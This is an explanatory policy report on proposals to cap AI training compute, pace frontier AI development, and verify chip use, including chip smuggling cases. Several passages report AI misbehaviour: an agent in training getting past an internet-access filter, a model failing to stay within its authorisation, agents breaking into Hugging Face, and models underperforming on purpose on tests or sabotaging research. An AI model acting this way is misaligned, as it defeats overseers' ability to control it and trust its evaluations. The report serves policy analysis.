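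Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data, wait for their written approval, and use only training methods from an approved list. The agreement's international technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. The draft would let people keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Aguirre would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency.

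### How quickly a cluster reaches each cap

The proposals measure computing power against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed from each of 100,000 H100s, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

| Total compute | Time with 100,000 H100s | Time with 10,000 H100s | A model below this line | A model above it |
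|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 9.5 months | Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Unknown |

The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI estimates. The other two follow from the models' published sizes and the formula C ≈ 6ND.

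A frontier developer could therefore exceed MIRI's cap in a single night. A run of that size costs only about a million dollars, so the cap would restrict many companies and universities as well as the leading laboratories. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be much higher, but training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, already took half that amount. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, but if the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026.

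### What a speed limit adds

Limiting the speed of computing clusters would give inspectors more time to notice a training run that breaks the size cap. *A Narrow Path* would allow clusters of up to 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. On such a cluster, a developer would need nearly eight years to break the cap of 10^27 FLOP.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s does the same for its much lower cap. With simpler, faster arithmetic than in the example above, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a single rack of Nvidia's newer chips would exceed it. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection to each other or work together on a task, so that a developer can't evade the limit by splitting a large cluster into many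 small ones.

Aguirre's limit on running models is meant to restrict how much a developer can do with a model after training it. A model with 500 billion weights needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s could produce at most 100 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies each writing ten tokens a second. With only a training cap, a developer could run far more copies than that, or let each one work much longer on a problem.

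Low caps are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. A hidden cluster of just under 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips.

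### Why these numbers

All four groups would limit compute because they would prefer to act before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests look for dangers people have already thought of and so may miss others. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably judge what a model might become able to do.

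MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It therefore chose a cap well below the frontier, although it did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It also expected an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls its choice a gamble and says negotiators should revisit the number.

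Al Ramiah and colleagues are less committed to a particular figure for the cap. They propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

*A Narrow Path* proposes measures intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti had earlier helped to write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft whose central measure is a ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute. Aguirre uses his figures in an example of how the US government could impose a limit, starting with an order to companies that do business in the United States or use American chips.

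None of these numbers is based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point. The thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 mostly reflects different views on how much progress to give up for a wider margin of safety. That disagreement is reasonable, but it means that a legislature adopting a cap would be judging how much risk is acceptable rather than applying a technical finding.

### Banning superintelligence by definition

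The permanent ban that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced on 3 September 2026 depends on what a system can do, not on the compute used to train it. Their summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and systems capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", according to WLRN.

A regulator would struggle to apply the first part because it does not specify which humans or tasks count. GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems that are beyond almost everyone, so a broad reading of it might cover a model already on sale. If a system had to match the best human at every mental task, the ban might apply only after a developer had built something extremely dangerous. Congress could choose a point in between, such as the performance of a typical professional across a list of occupations, but it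 would then face all the difficulties of writing an official test.

The second part describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and the developer would dispute the inference in court.

Scher and colleagues face the same problem, since they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They propose a legal presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar could add a similar presumption to their bill. Developers could then check before training whether they would exceed the limit, and the definition would still cover a dangerous system that fell below it.

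The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development also needs a threshold for what counts as advanced, because the pause would take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence. The bill's status is unclear. WLRN wrote in mid-September that the sponsors had yet to introduce it formally, while Common Dreams reported around the start of December that they had introduced it in September.

As of early December 2026, no known law capped training compute. The EU and the American states that use compute thresholds let developers train models of any size, as long as they meet the duties that apply above the threshold. WLRN's September survey of federal bills describes none that would set a cap.

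### Progress that a training cap would miss

A cap is less useful if developers can improve models without larger training runs. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments have based their rules on growth in pretraining just as companies are turning to other methods. MIRI lists this as one weakness of its own approach.

MIRI's draft deals with part of the problem by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. If a developer devotes 15 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run to work after pretraining, that work takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 150 times the limit. The limit would stop most large reinforcement-learning runs on older models but allow minor changes.

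*Keep the Future Human* tries to close the gap by also counting data preparation, fine-tuning and the compute behind any AI-generated material used in training. Suppose a company trains one model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a second with 5 × 10^26. Each run is under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but the second model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10^27. This would catch many distilled models. However, the count excludes the compute behind material that a person has significantly changed, so a company could hire people to edit the material and argue that the earlier compute no longer counted.

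Neither method limits what users can get from a finished model with better software, clearer instructions or more computing time. Scher and colleagues considered this tolerable because, as of August 2025, ordinary use of existing models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that governments that waited until it could would have to control how people used models as well as how companies trained them. Their judgement predates Claude Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it may be out of date.

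### Restricting research on algorithms

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat to a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* is meant to gain, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^17, which one H100 could do in 12 minutes. The trend may well slow long before then, but even a few more years of it would seriously weaken any cap.

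MIRI therefore proposes to restrict the research itself. Its draft agreement covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The agreement's technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue.

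Scher and colleagues defend the ban partly on the grounds that a sudden advance could undermine a cap with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

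The boundary would be hard to draw, though. A better way to train a model of proteins might work just as well on language, and its inventor might not know that at the start. The proposal would also restrict what scientists may say. The closest American precedent MIRI cites is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. MIRI notes that whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. A law on AI algorithms would affect far more people than the 1946 act, many of them working on products the public already uses.

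Without some restriction on research, a government would have to keep lowering its cap and finding smaller and smaller clusters. A cap on compute alone is therefore better suited to delaying superintelligence by a few years than to preventing it for decades.

### The stock of unused chips

Another objection is that a cap would lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Factories would keep making chips during the cap, so somebody could then immediately train a far larger model. Researchers call this a compute overhang.

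Suppose a cap holds the largest runs at 10^26 FLOP while the compute available for a single run grows fourfold each year. After six months, the length of the pause proposed in 2023, a developer could double the size of its largest run. After three years it could train a model with

4^3 × 10^26 = 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP,

or 64 times the old limit. Without the cap, developers would have built several models of intermediate size on the way, and testers could have learned from each one.

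A government could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in steps, say fourfold a year, with tests at each step. It could also slow the build-up of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. MIRI's draft would allow annual production limits that leave enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. Even without such limits, companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models, although demand for running existing models would keep many factories busy.

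These measures work only while the cap lasts. If a government suddenly abandoned it, or a company secretly broke it, the existing chips would be ready for use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that destroying the chips and closing the factories might force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, giving others time to intervene. They decided against this because it would stop people from using the chips to run today's models, and because they think inspectors could monitor the chips instead.

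### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

A cap would also delay any benefits the next models might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and try to limit it with exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, some of which could exceed the cap. But exemptions for specialised models would not help if the best medical system were a more capable general one. How much the delay matters depends on the danger it averts. MIRI argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably see the cap as a serious loss.

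The objection about rivals is harder to answer if only one country sets a limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so their draft depends on China's agreement. Aguirre proposes that the United States act first and make clear that it might lift the limit if other countries refuse to follow. This would reduce the damage from a failed attempt, but it would also give American companies a reason to keep their chips and research teams ready.

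*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about international restraint in practice, and somewhat less so about domestic regulation. It still finds some leverage, because frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. That leverage is greatest while a cap is high enough that only large clusters can exceed it.

Dario Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the meantime, he wants to slow development, which would require limits on how fast companies can move from one model to the next.

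## Limiting the pace of development

A limit on pace would let developers build any model if they took enough time, whereas a training cap forbids the largest models while it is in force but lets developers improve smaller ones as fast as they like. A delay helps only if people use the time well, and in 2023 it was hard to say how they would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later systems. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

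### Why automated research made speed an issue

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he wrote was mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

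Developers used to release new models every six to nine months, and then every three or four months once they had learned to train reasoning models. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents a further drop to one or two months as the cautious forecast for automated research. The boldest forecast it considers is superintelligence within a couple of years.

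Suppose a company needs six months to build a successor to its current model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the second successor will take three months and the third six weeks. A two-month safety test would fit within the first interval but not the third. A cap on training compute might not help, because AI systems might find ways to get more out of the same compute.

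### The proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request does not specify a measure, inspector or penalty. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a slowdown, proposed some of these details in *How to pace the US frontier*. It describes four options, which the group's researchers worked out in less than a week and call tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers.

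Amodei set out his own legislative proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Two of its five principles would directly affect pace. One would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors. The other would let regulators stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

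The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress to deal directly with the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare for it.

| Proposal | What would be measured | Who would measure it | What would happen at the limit |
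|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | Days since a much more capable model finished training | Evaluators inside the company; an agency could extend the wait | The model could not help to improve successors until the wait ended |
| Amodei: safety thresholds | The model's abilities and its safeguards | Government or government-approved testers | The regulator could stop training or deployment |
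| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | CAISI, with government evaluators inside companies | Companies would have to stay within the bounds or face civil penalties |
| Fist and colleagues | Whether automated research has become likely to pose severe risks | Government, using much more information from companies | Incentives to move resources to safer work |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares | Compute spent on customers and on published safety research | Auditors inside the company | Only the remaining compute could go to improving models |
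| AI Futures Project: age limit | Age of the models used in AI research | Auditors inside the company | Only models at least nine months old could help |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Estimated chance of an existential catastrophe | Several outside assessors | The company would have to bring the risk down |

Amodei's safety thresholds would tie the pace of development to a company's safeguards. A company could keep building at full speed if it improved them quickly, but would have to stop if it neglected them. This matches the danger better than a fixed delay, but regulators would have the difficult task of judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

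### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running out of control. The waiting period delays development by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model.

Without any limit, the company whose research doubles in speed with each model finishes three successors in ten and a half months. If no new model may help with research for two months after its training ends, the first successor still takes six months. The company then uses its old model for two months, completing a third of the work on the second successor, and the new model does the rest in another two. The second successor therefore takes four months instead of three. The third similarly takes two and a half months instead of one and a half, so all three are ready after twelve and a half months. The two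 waits of two months each delay the company by two months in total.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found the same effect using the AI Futures Project's more detailed model of automated research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. The figures depend on contested assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reason for the shortfall does not. Their estimate also excludes extensions by the agency, which could make the wait much longer. Even a short wait would give people time to examine a model before it started work on the next one.

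The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit would cause a longer delay, with the advantage of affecting companies most when progress was fastest. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the rule has little effect, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it. The public would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would also delay when a model could first sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

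Any such rule must define when a model's training ends, because developers save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and could use an unfinished one. To address this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. They could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps ten at first and later as many as 90. They could keep training the same weights in the meantime, because blocking that would encourage them to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

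The hash would let an auditor check whether and when the developer had registered a particular checkpoint, but not determine which models need registering. Under annawang's plan, the wait applies to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, so even a rule based on waiting time requires somebody to measure capability.

### Bounds on growth

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think that together these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

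The draft's wording suggests that companies might propose the bounds themselves. If so, CAISI would need the power to reject bounds that are too loose. Otherwise, a company could promise to grow no faster than it already planned to. CAISI's small budget would also make it hard to judge the bounds properly.

A regulator could enforce a bound on inputs before a project started, but it could enforce a bound on capabilities only after somebody had tested the new model. The regulator could then delay the model's use or the next training run, but it could not prevent the jump in capabilities that had already happened.

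### A capability index as a speedometer

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring growth with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gave GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a score of 167. That is a rise of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. If a law had allowed only 10 points a year, OpenAI would have had to hold back a model like Astra until about April 2027.

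Such a law would have to cover models that only the developer's staff use, since those are the ones that build successors. Outsiders would need access to these models to test them. The developer could run the tests itself, but it would have a reason to try less hard to get the model's best performance as results approached the limit. It could also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on such tasks and by having other AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

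For that, auditors would need access to the model itself and extensive records, which evaluators working under voluntary arrangements may not get. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. A law limiting the pace of development would therefore need to guarantee auditors' access and let them set some secret tests.

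A general index might also miss the ability that matters most here, which is speeding up AI research. One model could gain ten points by getting better at law and medicine without speeding up AI research, while another gained three points almost entirely by designing better experiments.

### How much of the research AI does

The share of research done by AI is a more direct measure of the danger, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal systems, according to a Fudan University summary of the company's figures. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged using its own models to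 make those ratings.

If a law set the limit at 50 per cent, Anthropic would be well over it on the first measure and well under it on the second. Developers could also change the figures without changing much else. For example, a company might count work as led by a human if an employee approves each of the model's plans after a quick glance.

Speed is a more useful measure than share. If AI did a fraction f of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by a factor of

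1 / (1 − f).

With f = 0.8, research would go five times as fast. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In this formula, that means f is about 0.5. A value below 0.8 is not surprising, since writing code is only part of research and experiments also have to wait for computing time.

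METR's figure is the best evidence so far that an outsider can estimate AI's effect on a developer's pace of progress. But METR had access because Anthropic had agreed in October to an outside assessment. The estimate also requires comparing the company's actual pace with its pace without AI, which nobody can observe. A developer facing a legal limit would have a strong incentive to dispute that comparison.

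These difficulties would be smaller if more of the underlying data were public. Fist and colleagues point out that companies disclose most information about automated research voluntarily or not at all. They want Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks, but would keep disclosure of data on AI progress and the extent of automation voluntary. Under that plan, a regulator trying to limit the pace of development would still be short of the data it needed.

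The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill, would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can speed up or automate AI research. Read literally, that phrase could exclude a model that does so only when researchers ask it to, which is how models are normally used.

### Moving resources to safer work

Fist and colleagues propose first setting thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies could keep earning money, and the country could keep using its chips.

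The AI Futures Project's compute shares are a compulsory version of this. In its example, a company with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 70,000 to serve outside customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for improving its models. To stop the customer work from feeding back into research, the company would have to agree not to train on that work or buy AI-generated data from others.

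Safety research is harder to define, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid most arguments about what counts by making companies publish the code and results. A company that used compute reserved for safety to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefits with its rivals. But it might also keep its best methods out of published safety work, making that work less relevant to real models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent.

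Auditors can check compute shares and waiting periods against records, but both are only loosely connected to the danger. The group's preferred option in principle, a limit on risk itself, has the opposite problem. Its example allows each company a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. With three companies, the combined chance after 17 months would be

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40 per cent.

The group gives this figure as an example of what might be achievable while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 per cent if development continued at full speed. These figures are guesses, and assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute share would apply equally to every company.

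### What companies did unasked

OpenAI has slowed its AI development several times since the July attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

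Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects have continued, dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. The company says the extra time helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

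Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, with an exemption for safety and security work. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, although the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop a major run, find useful work to do in the meantime, and restart the run weeks later. They are much weaker evidence about how a legal limit would work, because each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and could change its mind at any time. A law would also apply to companies that did not want to slow down and had reason to hide their research.

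The rest of the industry did not stop either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, one company cannot wait much longer alone without losing its position. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to agree on standards while legislation is pending, since laws take time. Sam Altman has said he agrees that frontier development needs to be paced, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a binding commitment from the other to slow down.

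### The case against slowing down

President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not slow its development. Republicans in Congress have followed his lead, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The task force under Jay Clayton has given companies dates for hiring auditors but has not announced any limit on how fast they may develop models.

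The strategic worry behind this position is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to close the gap if American companies halted, because China learns so much from American models and methods. By that estimate, the United States could delay development for months without losing its lead, especially if companies used the time to protect their model weights from theft, but not for several years.

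Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If companies hold back dangerous models themselves, a general limit would also delay safe ones. But this argument depends on every company recognising the danger in time, and OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing.

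Officials may also fail to write a good rule. Hyperdimensional complained in February that the public was relying on faith in the laboratories, but it opposed standards for automated research at that time because policymakers might design them badly. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that large developers would write the rules to keep newcomers out, and that nobody would restrain the officials who enforced them.

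Some people who want stronger laws also suspect Anthropic's motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's latest essay but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its October draft, which contained none of the essay's main ideas. Self-interest does not make a waiting period a bad idea, and a 60-day wait would delay Anthropic too. Bullock proposes testing the company by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

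### The case that pacing is too weak

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is now. The example of the company with the two-month wait supports his objection, because each new model still arrives sooner than the last. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield fear that companies would carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Representative Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

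Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI to help them. If making it safe takes many years, a slowdown only in the United States would use up the US lead over China long before the work is finished.

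## Checking how computing power is used

Training caps and most limits on pace would require checking how developers use their chips. A developer would normally declare its data centres and training runs, and a verifier, perhaps a national agency or an international body, would check the declaration. The verifier would have to find out where the chips are, who uses them, what they are running, how much computation they have done, and whether the developer left anything out.

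| Question | Main methods | State in early December 2026 | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Registers, inspections, remote location checks | Inspectors could start at once; Nvidia's tracking software covers over 100,000 chips | Millions of chips are already in use without such checks |
| Who uses them? | Customer checks by cloud providers | Compulsory for some exports under a US rule of November 2026 | A provider may not know who owns its customer |
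| What are they running? | Limits on network traffic, monitoring devices, security features in chips | Some parts exist, but secure systems need years of development | Some training resembles ordinary use |
| How much have they run? | Logs, power readings, recomputing samples | Mostly research | Both sides must trust the computers that do the checking |
| What is missing from the declaration? | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence | Governments already use these methods for other purposes | Small sites leave few signs |

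A verifier needs answers to all five questions, because a complete record of one data centre gives no evidence about another that the developer never declared.

### The smallest site worth monitoring

The difficulty depends on how few chips could break the rule. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and six months last about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, a developer would need

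10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 1,600 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site draws about one kilowatt of power per H100. They also describe the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need. This equipment is often the only thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

| Compute reached in six months | H100s needed | Power | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
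| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 160 kW | Packaged units like those on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 16 MW | Large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 160 MW | The same, on a much larger scale |

If a cap has to hold for two years, the verifier must watch for sites a quarter of these sizes. Most research on verification assumes larger sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is at the lower edge of that range, and MIRI's cap of 10^24 is well below it.

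### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands or moves to another data centre. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would work under a low cap as well as a high one, because the verifier would follow each chip individually.

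Someone still has to check that the chips are at their registered locations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could do this immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. However, the owner, and often a foreign government, must let the inspectors in.

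A location check can be done from a distance. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most

0.005 × 300,000 / 2 = 750 km

away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated the method with H100s.

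A fast reply is therefore strong evidence, but a slow one proves little, because network congestion can also delay a reply. A chip that does not answer may be in another country or switched off, so the verifier would need the right to inspect. The method also fails if anyone extracts the secret key, since another device could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

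### Megaspeed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling since then shows how hard it is to track where chips end up. According to Transformer, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Shell companies in countries such as Malaysia often import the chips legally, relabel them, ship them on and disappear. Some shipments contain as many as 10,000 chips.

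The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites trade records, reviewed by Bloomberg, that show that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. That would buy nearly 150,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though the comparison is rough because the purchases probably included other hardware. One per cent of 150,000 chips could perform almost 10^25 FLOP in six months, so a register that was 99 per cent accurate for this one customer could still miss a site large enough to matter.

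The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, less than four weeks after the Times reported that US officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

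Even when the US blacklisted Megaspeed, the official notice cited only a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. After about two years, the public still does not know whether any of its chips went to China illegally.

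How much the listing adds is also in doubt. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argued that it would have almost no effect because Commerce left out a designation that covers chips made abroad. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, other rules already cover those chips, and Commerce will now normally refuse Megaspeed a licence.

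### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has been considering since May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location check or another way of monitoring stock for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it does not specify a method. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

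The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package. The act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. Commerce would then have to write the detailed requirements.

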